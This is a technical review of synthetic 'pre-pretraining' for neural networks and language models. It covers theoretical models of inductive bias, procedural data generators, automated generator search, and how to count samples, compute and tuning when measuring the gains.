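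Under a squared penalty, splitting a weight of 1 into two halves cuts the penalty from 1 to 0.5, so the network spreads its weight over many old features. Under a penalty proportional to the size of the weight, splitting leaves the penalty unchanged, and the network tends to use few new features. Lippl and Lindsey tested this with 1,000 inputs. Each task used 40 of them, and the tasks had 20 or 30 in common. The fine-tuned networks did better than both networks trained only on the new task and networks that trained only the second layer after pretraining, so they evidently reused the old features and added a few new ones.

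However, Lippl and Lindsey proved that, for each input, any increase in the preference for old features comes with an equal decrease in the preference for using few features. A network can still have some of each, which is useful when the new task needs a small subset of the features from pretraining. They found that multiplying all the weights by a factor below 1 after pretraining moves the diagonal network into this middle range. The same rescaling improved a convolutional image classifier that they pretrained on 98 categories and fine-tuned on two others. It made a vision transformer worse, perhaps because that network was already in the middle range.

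*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of extremely small starting weights and derives a formula for the error on the new task. The method comes from statistical physics and is not fully rigorous, but the formula matched the paper's simulations. With large starting weights, the network can lose two advantages in fine-tuning, its preference for features learned in pretraining and its preference for using few features.

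In this model, the balance between the two layers at the start of pretraining affects how the network later fine-tunes. If the second layer starts out larger than the first, the first layer's features stay small, and resetting the second layer leaves a network with small weights overall, which is biased toward using few features. If the first layer starts out larger, pretraining leaves strong features, and fine-tuning mostly reuses them. The balance has no effect on the solution to the pretraining task itself, so two networks can behave identically after pretraining and still have different biases on the next task.

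The better balance between the layers depends on the new task. In one comparison, the pretraining task used a tenth of the inputs. A large first layer gave lower error when the new task used the same tenth, and a large second layer gave lower error when the new task used only a tenth of those inputs. A large second layer could also help when both tasks used the same inputs if there were too few pretraining examples to learn the source task properly, because fine-tuning then had to correct the old features. Cheap pretraining is short, so its features may often need such correction.

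Anguita and colleagues also tested the idea on image classifiers, using fifty random splits with 98 categories for pretraining and two for fine-tuning. Shrinking the early layers' weights at the start of pretraining improved accuracy after fine-tuning. But the ranking of the amounts of shrinking was inconsistent, and the experiments did not control how many features the tasks shared. The results are therefore stronger evidence that starting weights matter than that the details of the formula are correct.

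### Learning the parts before the whole

None of these models explains why the parts of a task should come before the whole. To see why, consider functions that a few examples are enough to identify but that gradient descent struggles to find. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is the product of three of them, x₁x₂x₃, which is called a parity. There are about 166 million ways to choose three inputs from 1,000, but a program that checks every choice needs only a few dozen examples to find the right one.

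Early in training, gradient descent mostly strengthens simple features that correlate with the answer, rather than checking every choice. Here, no single input or pair of inputs correlates with the answer. For example, the average of x₁ times the answer is the average of x₂x₃, which is zero. The correlation appears only once the network has combined x₁ with both x₂ and x₃.

If the answer is instead x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the input x₁ correlates with it by itself, so the network can pick x₁ out from 1,000 candidates. Once it has a feature for x₁, it has 999 candidates for the second input, and once it has one for x₁x₂, it has 998 for the third. That makes about 3,000 possibilities instead of 166 million. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) studied functions like this, where a chain of simpler terms leads up to each complicated one. They proved that a certain class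 of networks, trained layer by layer, learns such functions in a reasonable number of steps by combining simple features into more complex ones. In experiments, more standard networks with ordinary training also learned them.

A staircase function includes simpler terms that help a network learn the harder ones. When the target task lacks these terms, pretraining can supply them. For example, a network could train first on x₁, then on x₁x₂, and finally on x₁x₂x₃. As long as it kept what it had learned, it would have to learn only one new combination at each stage. Designing this curriculum requires knowing the parts of the target function.

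Beginning with easier inputs can help the network without naming the parts. Suppose each input is +1 three quarters of the time in a first phase. The answer is still x₁x₂x₃, but it now has a covariance of 0.1875 with each of x₁, x₂ and x₃, and of zero with each of the other 997 inputs. The network can therefore learn to rely on the three relevant inputs before it moves on to balanced ones. An exhaustive search would not need the first phase in this example, but the phase changes which solutions gradient descent can reach.

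Ito and colleagues' task is probably not hard in this way, since their network without pretraining learned it from 60 contexts.

### Where real networks break the assumptions

The result about the nearest solution carries over to a nonlinear network only if the weights hardly move during training, so that the output changes almost linearly with them. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) covers this case. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) goes a little further and proves that gradient descent ends close to the nearest solution if the network's output varies smoothly enough with the weights near their starting values. The same paper notes that a short path from the start only hints at good performance on new data. Neither result applies when fine-tuning changes the features a lot.

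Common training methods also weaken the effect of the starting weights. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights at every step, gradually erases the part of w₀ that training would otherwise leave unchanged, which is the part through which pretraining helps in the linear model. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so the total change is no longer a combination of the training inputs, and the final weights need not be the nearest to w₀ that fit the data. This is consistent with the weaker effect of the starting weights that Das and colleagues measured under Adam.

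The linear formula also assumes that the model has more weights than training examples and fits those examples exactly. A language model in ordinary pretraining does not fit its text exactly. Under the linear theory, the starting weights stop mattering once there is enough data, so pre-pretraining would not help a model that trains on enough text. In a deep network, the starting weights can matter for longer than this, because the loss has many low points and training usually stops before it reaches one.

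The bound of Du and colleagues assumes that the source and target tasks share exactly the same features. This is a reasonable approximation for two sets of photographs, but much less obviously so for balanced brackets and web pages. Nobody can give a value of k for such a pair, and finding out which features a pretrained transformer's weights hold takes experiments on the weights.

The gain from pretraining depends on the features that the network learned from the first dataset. Tahir and colleagues proved that, for this reason, standard measures of the distance between the two datasets need not track the gain, so comparing the datasets before training may not predict it. The features depend on the starting weights and the training method as well as on the data, so two networks pretrained on the same task can get different amounts of help from it.

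## How is cheap pretraining data made and used?

Ito and colleagues built their exercises from the 12 known rules of their task, but nobody can break down English or computer code that way. Researchers who pretrain language models therefore write programs that generate exercises in general skills, such as remembering an earlier symbol or working out a hidden rule, and test whether these help with text.

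### What the generators produce

The model trains on generated data in the same way as on text, by learning to predict each next token in a sequence.

Some of the most common generators produce balanced brackets. The k-Dyck language has k types of bracket, which must close in the reverse of their opening order, as in `([{}])`. Jiang and colleagues generate 128-token sequences from left to right. At each position, their program opens a new bracket with probability 0.49 and otherwise closes the one that opened last. When there are just enough positions left to close every open bracket, it stops opening new ones. A model can predict the type of every closing bracket exactly, but only if it keeps track of the latest bracket still open, which may be far back in the sequence.

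In k-Shuffle Dyck, the types can cross, as in `([{])}`, where the square bracket closes while the curly one inside it is still open. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) defines the language as a shuffle of k one-bracket languages, so each type must balance by itself. The sequence `([)]` belongs to it. The sequence `[])[(` does not, because a round bracket closes before any has opened. Any type with an open bracket can close next, so a model has to keep a separate count for each type. Hu and colleagues use 64 types, and they match the nesting depths across their bracket languages so that depth cannot explain a difference in results. (Confusingly, Stern and colleagues call the interleaved version "k-Dyck".)

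Jiang and colleagues also use simple operations on lists of symbols. The arrow in the table stands for a separator token.

| Operation | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Copy | 1 2 3 → 1 2 3 |
| Reverse | 1 2 3 → 3 2 1 |
| Sort | 3 1 2 → 1 2 3 |
| Set (remove duplicates) | 1 2 2 → 1 2 |
| Delete (remove a named symbol) | 1 2 3, 2 → 1 3 |
| Union (join two lists without duplicates) | 1 2, 2 3 → 1 2 3 |
| Stack (P removes the top symbol) | 1 2 3 P → 2 1 |

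The symbols before the arrow are random, so the training loss counts only the tokens after it. In the stack example, the program puts 1, 2 and 3 on a pile, then removes 3, and the model must list what remains from top to bottom.

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change in steps under the same local rule. In rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. If the ends of the row are joined, 0 0 0 1 0 becomes 0 0 1 1 0, then 0 1 1 1 0, then 1 1 0 1 0. The model learns to predict the next row.

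Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, replace the fixed rule with a random one. Their neural cellular automata (NCA) have a 12-by-12 grid in which each cell has one of ten states. The program fills the grid at random and gives a tiny neural network random weights, which are never trained. The network takes the 3-by-3 block around a cell and scores each possible next state, and the cell nearly always moves to the state with the highest score. The program repeatedly updates all the cells at once and records the series of grids, called a rollout.

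Some random rules give trivially predictable rollouts, so Lee and colleagues compress every rollout with the file compressor gzip and keep only those whose compressed size is more than half the original. A rollout that gzip can barely compress can still be almost perfectly predictable for a model that has learned the rule.

The program turns each grid into tokens by cutting it into 36 blocks of 2 by 2 cells. Each cell has ten possible states, so there are 10,000 possible blocks, and each block has its own token. For example, a block with 3 and 1 in its top row and 4 and 1 in its bottom row becomes token 3 + 1 × 10 + 4 × 100 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,413. The program writes the 36 tokens in reading order between a start marker and an end marker, then does the same for the next grid. A sequence of 2,048 tokens holds 53 complete grids that all follow one rule, and the next sequence has a new rule.

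Models can practice logical steps on formal derivations such as "P; P implies Q; Q implies R; therefore Q; therefore R." *PRECOCIAL* reuses a set of tasks from 2021 that separates three kinds of inference. For example, the rule might be A + B = B + A, the case A = x and B = 2y, and the result x + 2y = 2y + x. The model predicts the result from the rule and the case in deduction, the case from the rule and the result in abduction, and the rule from the case and the result in induction.

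Random recurrent networks produce sequences with no rule that a person could easily name. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026), the generator has a hidden state h, a list of numbers that changes after every token x:

hₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + W hₜ₋₁ + b

A, W and b hold random numbers that never change. Further random numbers turn hₜ into a probability for each possible next token, and the program draws the next token from those probabilities. Suppose h is a single number that starts at 0. At each step it halves, then rises by 1 if the token is "a" or falls by 1 if it is "b". The odds of "b" against "a" as the next token are e^(2h). After "a", h is 1 and the probability of "b" is 0.88. After "a b a", h is 0.75 and the probability is 0.82. Both sequences end in "a", so a model needs the earlier tokens to get the probability right.

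### From generated data to a language model

Generation costs very little. Lee and colleagues could produce their full 164 million NCA tokens on an ordinary processor within minutes.

A model with random weights then trains briefly on this data. Jiang and colleagues use 2 to 20 million tokens before 655 million to 1.6 billion tokens of real data, and Lee and colleagues use their 164 million before 4 to 98 billion. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) follows Hu and colleagues in training for 500 steps. Step counts are hard to compare because the number of tokens per step varies. At Yamaguchi and colleagues' 2.1 million tokens per step, 500 steps cover about a billion tokens, a twentieth of the 21 billion that follow. In Hu and colleagues' largest run, 500 steps would be about 80 million tokens.

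Training longer on the generated data doesn't always help. Jiang and colleagues found that the Set and Union tasks helped later training on web text most when the model had learned them only moderately well. With Sort, the loss on web text kept falling as the loss on the task fell.

The next step is to transfer the pretrained weights to the language model. A transformer, the standard design for language models, begins with an embedding table, which gives each token a list of numbers. A stack of layers, called the body, then processes these lists. Attention layers combine information from different positions, and small feedforward networks called MLPs work on each position separately. An output layer turns the result into probabilities for the next token. The body keeps its pretrained weights. The embedding table and output layer often can't, because NCA token 1,413 has nothing to do with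 the piece of a word with that number in a text vocabulary. Lee et al. and Stern et al. therefore give these two parts new starting weights.

Yamaguchi and colleagues avoid the mismatch by writing the symbols as integers and splitting them into tokens with the ordinary text tokenizer. The vocabulary stays the same, so every weight can carry over.

The optimizer also starts fresh after the switch. Adam and similar optimizers keep running averages of recent updates for each weight, and these still reflect the old data, so Yamaguchi and colleagues clear them and restart the schedule that sets the size of each step. Stern and colleagues found that the reset itself raised the final loss when the first phase was ordinary text, so they skip it in that case.

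Training on real data then begins, usually with every weight free to change.

### Meta-training

Generated tasks are also used in meta-learning, or meta-training, which lowers the loss that remains after the network has had some practice on each task, rather than the loss on the tasks directly as in plain pretraining.

Model-agnostic meta-learning, introduced in 2017, does this with two loops. The inner loop picks a task, copies the current starting weights, trains the copy for a few steps on a few examples, and measures its loss on other examples of the same task. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights to lower these losses across many tasks, then discards the copies.

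A model with a single weight w shows the difference between plain pretraining and meta-training. Suppose task A has loss w² and task B has loss 4(w − 1)². Plain pretraining minimises the sum of the two losses and ends at w = 0.8, near B's optimum because B's loss is steeper. Meta-training minimises the sum of the losses after an inner loop, here one gradient step on each task from the same starting weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, that step covers a fifth of the distance to A's optimum and four fifths of the distance to B's. Meta-training therefore ends at w = 0.2, close to the optimum of the task that is slower to learn. Before the step, the total loss is 2.6 at the meta-trained start and 0.8 at the plain one. After it, the total is 0.13 from the meta-trained start and 0.42 from the plain one.

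Meta-training costs more per update, because every turn of the outer loop contains several short training runs.

A language model that learns from the sequence it is reading needs no inner loop of weight changes, and ordinary training serves as the outer loop. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-weight model on sequences that each came from a new random recurrent generator. Because no generator was repeated, the model could lower its loss only by inferring each one from the beginning of its sequence. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the model on Wikipedia in six languages, although it had never trained on any text. Its loss fell from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes of context.

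The model trained on 150 billion tokens, about 900 times as many as Lee and colleagues used, so this was not cheap pretraining. Real text also influenced the training indirectly, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the generator's settings based on how well the trained model did on natural language.

NCA data is partly meta-training data, although Lee and colleagues use it for plain pretraining. Each NCA rollout has its own rule, which the model has to infer from the earlier grids. In sorting data, by contrast, every sequence follows the same rule, so a model can store that rule in its weights.

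### Choosing and combining data

Most researchers choose their generators by hand, but NCA data has an adjustable level of complexity, and Lee and colleagues found that the best level depended on the target. Perplexity on web text was lowest with rollouts that gzip compressed to more than 50% of their original size, and perplexity on Python code was lowest with rollouts in the 30–40% range. The web text itself compresses to 60–70% and the code to 32%. This suggests matching the complexity of the NCA data to that of the target, though two datasets are too few to establish a rule.

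Another option is to mix several kinds of data. Jiang and colleagues mixed Set and Union in different proportions, kept the total number of tokens fixed, and began each sequence with a token identifying its type. Many mixtures gave lower perplexity than either type alone, on both Wikipedia text and Java code.

Researchers can also pretrain separate models and assemble a new one from their layers. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, took the attention layers from a model pretrained on Set and the MLPs from one pretrained on rule 110. Jiang and colleagues report the same experiment in their 2026 paper. After fine-tuning, the tiny two-layer models had these accuracies, in per cent:

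| Starting weights | Find a stored value | Addition | Addition, digits reversed | Sorting | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 | 57.4 |
| Attention layers from Set | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 | 80.6 |
| Whole model from rule 110 | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 | 62.0 |
| Set attention, rule 110 MLPs | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 | 89.3 |

The assembled model has the best average because it isn't weak on any task. Jiang and colleagues call the effects additive, but this is too strong, since another model did better on both kinds of addition. The assembled model's lead over random weights on reversed addition is also smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Jiang and colleagues picked these two sources because they already knew that their strengths were complementary, so the result doesn't show how often such a combination would work.

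### Searching for a generator automatically

*PRECOCIAL* automates the choice. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, writes a Python program that generates training sequences from abstract symbols, and a check rejects any program that contains common English words. The search pretrains a small transformer with 690,000 weights on the first program's data for 15,000 steps, then fine-tunes a copy on the target data for up to 10,000 steps. The program's score is the copy's perplexity on held-out data.

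In each of nine more rounds, the language model receives the current program, the recent scores and 300 bytes of target data, and returns a complete rewrite of the program, which may add, remove or change any rule. The small network then trains for 5,000 steps on the new data, starting from its last accepted state, and the search fine-tunes and scores a new copy of it. If the score is worse than the best so far, the search restores the previous program and network.

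Two earlier methods for improving programs with a language model, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, would train a new network for each candidate program. With ten candidates, that takes 150,000 pretraining steps, compared with 60,000 for PRECOCIAL. In a direct comparison, PRECOCIAL's final networks had a perplexity 0.23 lower than FunSearch's, which could be chance (p = 0.15), and 0.30 lower than AlphaEvolve's (p = 0.037). Part of the advantage comes from extra pretraining, because PRECOCIAL's network could receive up to 60,000 steps, while each FunSearch or AlphaEvolve network received 15,000.

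To compare the programs themselves, the researchers pretrained new networks for 60,000 steps on each data source and fine-tuned them for 10,000. They measured perplexity per byte on encyclopedia articles (WikiText-103), short stories (TinyStories) and two collections of Python code.

| Pretraining data | WikiText-103 | TinyStories | CodeParrot | CodeSearchNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.595 | 2.932 | 3.204 | 5.511 |
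| Jiang and colleagues' generators | 5.688 | 2.942 | 3.388 | 4.766 |
| 28 hand-written rules | 5.466 | 2.887 | 3.298 | 4.495 |
| Language model's first program | 5.455 | 2.875 | 3.293 | 4.295 |
| Program after the search | 5.284 | 2.810 | 3.207 | 3.996 |

The searched programs beat every other source of data on all four datasets. Their average gain over no pretraining was 0.486, but more than three quarters of that came from CodeSearchNet. On WikiText-103, they improved the result from 2.48 to 2.40 bits per byte, about 3%. On CodeParrot, they gave no gain, and all the other sources did worse than no pretraining, a mild case of negative transfer.

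The advantage over no pretraining also shrinks with more fine-tuning, from 1.69 after 2,000 steps to 0.31 after 20,000. Networks without pretraining needed about 12,000 fine-tuning steps to match what networks pretrained with the searched programs reached in 10,000, and the 10,000 excludes the 60,000 steps of pretraining.

The same method helped on four puzzles, again with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, networks solved 8.6% of test problems after pretraining on the searched programs, 1.9% with the hand-written rules and 0.7% with no pretraining. In Blocksworld, which requires planning how to restack blocks, the figures were 21.6%, 1.9% and zero. The 21.6% average is unreliable because three of the nine runs with searched programs solved nothing and others solved many problems.

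The language model seems to contribute varied proposals more than knowledge of the target. When the researchers hid the Blocksworld data from it, none of the 298 rules it added concerned planning, yet the resulting networks solved 19.6% of the problems. Random edits to the first program did worse than the language model's rewrites on all four text and code datasets, so inventing new rules does matter. General rules such as nesting, sorting and copying still produced 43–74% of the final programs' data. This may be why programs the search found for Blocksworld and Sokoban did about as well on text and code as programs found for those datasets. But the WikiText-103 program had no clear advantage over the hand-written rules on the other three text and code datasets (a difference of 0.035, p = 0.55).

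A score that takes less compute might make longer searches possible. *PRECOCIAL* tested epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a network picks up from a dataset, calculated as the area between the network's training loss curve and its final loss. Across 26 programs, those with higher epiplexity tended to have lower perplexity on WikiText-103 (rank correlation −0.64). Epiplexity separated broad sources of data better than it ranked programs from the same search, so it could rule out poor generators but probably not replace the fine-tuning test.

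The experiments are also very small. Each task had only three searches of ten candidates, and the largest network had 3.4 million weights, while Jiang and colleagues' largest model had nearly 400 times as many. After 10,000 fine-tuning steps on WikiText-103, the lead over no pretraining was 1.25 for a network with 150,000 weights but only 0.20 for the largest one. Larger networks started with a bigger lead but lost it sooner, and they had the same amount of generated data as the small ones. Nobody has tested whether more generated data would preserve the lead.

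## How should samples, compute and prior knowledge be counted?

Pretraining on the programs that *PRECOCIAL* found saved a network about 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the pretraining itself took 60,000 steps. The pretraining is therefore a gain for someone who already has the pretrained network, but a large net loss for someone who has to train it for a single task, because only the second person's total includes the 60,000 steps.

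### Ratios and the break-even point

Choose a level of accuracy on the target task. Let n₀ be the number of target samples that a network needs to reach it from random weights, n₁ the number it needs after pretraining, and S the number of pretraining samples. The saving can then be expressed as:

- target ratio = n₀ / n₁
- total ratio = n₀ / (S + n₁)
- break-even number of tasks = S / (n₀ − n₁)

The target ratio leaves out the pretraining samples, and the total ratio counts all of them toward one task. The break-even number applies when several later tasks share one pretraining phase. If T tasks each have the same n₀ and n₁, they need T × n₀ samples without pretraining and S + T × n₁ with it. These totals are equal when T = S / (n₀ − n₁), which is the break-even number. If pretraining makes the target task harder to learn, n₁ is larger than n₀ and pretraining increases the total however many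 tasks share it.

Suppose n₀ is 10,000 and n₁ is 1,000. The target ratio is 10 in every row of this table.

| Pretraining samples | Cost of one, relative to a target sample | Total ratio | Break-even number of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6,000 | 1 | 1.43 | 0.67, so one task is enough |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.48 | 2.2, so three tasks |
| 6,000 | 0.1 | 6.25 | 0.07, so one task is enough |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 3.33 | 0.22, so one task is enough |

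On a single task, the pretrained network in the second row uses more than twice as many samples as one trained from scratch. Three tasks would need 30,000 samples from scratch and 23,000 with shared pretraining.

The last two rows multiply S by 0.1 because a pretraining sample may be much shorter or simpler than a target sample, and so need less compute. The right weight depends on which resource is scarce. If human labels are scarce, program-generated samples should have a weight near zero, and the target ratio is about right. If compute is scarce, the weight should reflect all the compute used on the pretraining samples.

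Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, distinguish two ways to compare systems that learn from rewards by trial and error. Weak transfer leaves out the time spent on earlier training, and strong transfer counts it. To plot strong transfer, researchers shift the pretrained system's learning curve to the right by the time it spent on earlier tasks. An early example, *Autonomous Inter-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning Domains*, reports both measures for a simulated ball game. Practice with three players against two reduced the time needed to learn the four-against-three version, and could also reduce the total time including the practice.

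Ito and colleagues reported a factor of up to 4.23, which is a total ratio. Their pretrained network needed no target samples, so its target ratio is infinite.

In meta-learning, S should include the data used in the outer loop. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) describes meta-trained networks as sample-efficient but domain-specific, and studies them only after extensive outer-loop training. The model that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich tested on Wikipedia is an extreme case, because it was given a million bytes of context after earlier training on 150 billion tokens.

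### Same accuracy or same number of samples

These ratios compare the number of samples needed to reach a fixed accuracy, so they measure the horizontal gap between two learning curves. Many experiments instead measure the vertical gap, by comparing accuracy at a fixed number of samples.

The two ratios can differ greatly. In the linear model with 1,000 weights, pretraining on the similar task cuts the error to a fifth at any fixed number of examples below 1,000. But the target ratio is only 1.8 at an error of 0.1 (900 examples without pretraining against 500 with it), and 1.04 at an error of 0.01 (990 against 950). If the pretraining took 2,000 samples, the break-even number of tasks would be 5 at an error of 0.1 and 50 at an error of 0.01.

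On a flat curve, by contrast, a tiny gain in accuracy is worth many samples. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews evidence that many curves follow a power law, with error proportional to n⁻ᵇ for some constant b. A 10% lower error at a fixed sample size is then worth 23% more samples if b is 0.5, and nearly three times as many if b is 0.1. This is how the largest model of Hu and colleagues could have a loss only about 0.6% below the baseline's and still match the baseline with 33% fewer tokens.

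Learning curves can also cross. A network that keeps its pretrained layers frozen may learn quickly and then stop improving. In the calculation by Tahir and colleagues, such a network's error never fell below 0.19. Pretraining looks excellent if the target error is 0.3, but at a target of 0.1, n₁ doesn't exist because the frozen network never reaches it. Viering and Loog point out that a single summary number hides these crossings. The area under the learning curve, a popular summary, averages performance over the chosen sample sizes, so it can't distinguish a method that is better with little data from one that is better with a lot.

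Accuracy sometimes falls as data is added, so a network can reach the chosen accuracy, lose it and reach it again, which gives n₀ more than one value. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, tested 28 learning methods on 265 datasets and found that in about 14% of the learning curves, error rose at some point or departed significantly from the usual pattern of diminishing returns. For small feedforward neural networks, the figure was 27.9%. The datasets were tabular and most of the methods were classical, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. They are still a good reason to run each sample size several times and to report the ratios at more than one accuracy.

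Viering and Loog add that the best training settings can depend strongly on the number of samples, so researchers should ideally retune them at each point on the learning curve. Otherwise, a gap between two curves may partly reflect settings that suit one sample size better than another.

### Converting a gain in perplexity

For language models, the vertical gap is usually a difference in loss or perplexity. Stern and colleagues reproduced a 5.4% perplexity gain from pretraining on neural cellular automata, using the original study's method for setting the starting weights. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token, so the loss fell by

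log₂(1 / 0.946) ≈ 0.08 bits per token.

If a token averages 4.5 bytes, this is about 0.018 bits per byte. A model that starts at 1 bit per byte would improve by less than 2% in that unit, compared with 5.4% in perplexity. For small gains, the percentage in perplexity is larger than the percentage in loss whenever the loss is above about 1.44 bits per token, as it is for most ordinary text. Absolute differences in bits are safer to compare because they don't depend on the starting loss.

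### Three ways to set up the comparison

Stern and colleagues add compute-matched experiments to Jiang and colleagues' additive and substitutive settings. These experiments fix the total number of arithmetic operations and use a share of them for pretraining.

| Design | Baseline | Pretrained model | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | n target samples | The same n, plus S pretraining samples | Does pretraining add anything to this target data? |
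| Substitutive | n₀ target samples | S pretraining samples and just enough target samples to match | How much target data can pretraining replace? |
| Compute-matched | The whole compute budget on target data | Part of the same budget on pretraining | Is pretraining the best use of this compute? |

The same method can succeed in two of these designs and fail in the third. Suppose n₀ is 10,000, n₁ is 1,000, S is 20,000 and every sample takes the same compute. In an additive comparison with 1,000 target samples, the pretrained network reaches the required accuracy and the baseline falls short. In a substitutive comparison, pretraining replaces 90% of the target data. In a compute-matched comparison with a budget of 21,000 samples, the pretrained network just reaches the required accuracy, while the baseline can train on more than twice the 10,000 target samples it needs and probably ends up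 more accurate.

A chemist with 1,000 labelled molecules and idle computers should care about the additive result, while a company with more web text than it has the compute to process should care about the compute-matched one. The substitutive design is useful to both because it gives actual values for n₀ and n₁. In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, 2.1 million procedural tokens replaced about 45% of 655 million tokens of web text, so the target ratio is 1.82 and the total ratio is 1.81. When S is this small, counting it hardly changes the ratio, and the debate is about whether the saving is real.

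Matching compute takes more care than matching tokens. Generated data usually has a small vocabulary, so the output layer is smaller and each token needs fewer operations. Stern and colleagues therefore measure the operations per training step in each phase and divide the budget by that number, which gives the synthetic phase some extra steps. In most of these experiments, they also search for the best model size separately for each method, because the best size may depend on the data. In their largest run, where the output layer is a small part of the model, they match tokens instead, comparing 0.5 billion synthetic tokens plus 49.5 billion text tokens with 50 billion text tokens.

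A baseline with spare compute but no more data can also train on the same data again. Stern and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, but gains diminished rapidly after that. So when they limit the text to 100 million tokens, their compute-matched baseline repeats it. If the baseline in an additive comparison doesn't repeat its data, the gain attributed to pretraining can be one that a few more passes would also have produced.

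If training repeats examples, n₀ also needs to be defined as a count of either presentations or distinct examples. Suppose a network without pretraining reaches the required accuracy after four passes over 2,500 examples, which is 10,000 presentations, and the pretrained network reaches it after one pass over 1,000. The target ratio is then 10 in presentations and 2.5 in distinct examples. A study that makes claims about both compute and data needs to report both counts.

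### The lesson of ImageNet

Computer vision researchers had a similar argument years ago. They usually built object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture, by pretraining a network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and then fine-tuning it on a smaller detection dataset. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested whether the pretraining was necessary. They trained the same detector from ImageNet weights and from random weights on about 118,000 pictures from the COCO dataset, using training schedules of five lengths. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

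| Approximate passes over COCO | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 | 72 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From random weights | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| From ImageNet weights | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |

ImageNet pretraining appeared to add 3.5 points on the shortest schedule, which was typical for fine-tuning, but it added nothing on the longest. The short schedule suited networks that could already detect edges and textures, while a randomly initialized network still had to learn to do so.

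It may seem unfair to give the fresh network three times as much training. But He and colleagues point out that the pretrained one had already made about 100 passes over ImageNet. They count samples as images, as labelled objects and as pixels. Their assumptions, including one object per ImageNet picture and seven per COCO picture, give approximately these totals:

| Unit | ImageNet, then 24 passes over COCO | 72 passes over COCO from random weights |
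| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 131 million | 8.5 million |
| Objects | 148 million | 60 million |
| Pixels | 9.4 trillion | 9.1 trillion |

The pretrained detector used 15 times as many images but almost the same number of pixels, because COCO images are about 21 times larger than the pretraining images. Pixel count is a better measure of compute here than image count, though still a rough one.

The table also doesn't compare the detectors at equal accuracy, since the one trained from scratch scored a point higher. It needed only 48 passes over COCO to beat the pretrained detector's 40.3, which is about 6.1 trillion pixels against 9.4 trillion for the pretrained detector, including ImageNet pretraining. Starting from ImageNet weights therefore saved each new detector roughly 24 passes. On those figures, pretraining breaks even after 46 detectors if every image counts the same, or three if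 every pixel does. Anyone could download the weights, so the field as a whole easily passed either number. Pretraining was sensible and saved researchers a lot of time, but on a dataset of this size it was not evidence of better generalisation.

The two detectors still tied on 10,000 COCO pictures, scoring 26.0 with pretraining and 25.9 without. On 1,000 pictures, the pretrained detector scored 9.9, while the one started from random weights scored 3.5, or 5.4 after the researchers tuned its settings. Both detectors fitted the 1,000 training pictures, so longer training could not have closed this gap. ImageNet did supply a useful inductive bias at this size, and finding it required a learning curve that extended down to small datasets.

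The experiment also shows why reading n₀ from the middle of one long run inflates it and overstates the gain from pretraining. The score jumped whenever the schedule cut the size of the training steps, so a fresh network halfway through a long schedule scores worse than it would have if its schedule had ended there. Separate runs of different lengths avoid the problem.

### Tuning, validation and the search for data

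A published learning curve usually leaves out the many runs researchers needed to find good settings. If pretraining takes more tuning than the baseline, the extra trials should be counted too. Suppose a researcher tries 30 settings for a baseline with 10,000 samples, and 60 settings for a pretrained network with 6,000 pretraining and 1,000 target samples, repeating both phases each time. The baseline uses 300,000 sample presentations and the pretrained network 420,000, so counting the tuning lowers the total ratio of baseline to pretrained presentations from 1.43 to 0.71.

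Stern and colleagues allowed up to 30 trials per search. Their baseline had four settings to tune, and the networks with a separate synthetic phase had eight. In some experiments they also ran the synthetic-phase search with two different optimizers and kept the better result. This gave pretraining more chances to do well, so their finding that it brought no gain at matched compute is more convincing. The same imbalance in a study that reported a gain would be a reason to doubt that gain.

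Researchers choose settings by testing them on validation examples held out from training. If these examples come from the target task, they are target samples too. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) studied claims that language models can learn a task from a handful of examples. The models' performance depends heavily on the prompt (the wording around the examples), and earlier studies had chosen their prompts using many more labelled examples.

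Perez and colleagues tested nine language models on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, with five examples and up to 16 candidate prompts for each kind. When they chose the prompt using only those five examples, accuracy was 5–7 points lower than with the best prompt, which they identified from held-out examples, as earlier work had. Choosing from five examples closed only 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. They conclude that a few-shot method tuned on validation data should be compared with ordinary training on the same total number of examples, including the validation examples.

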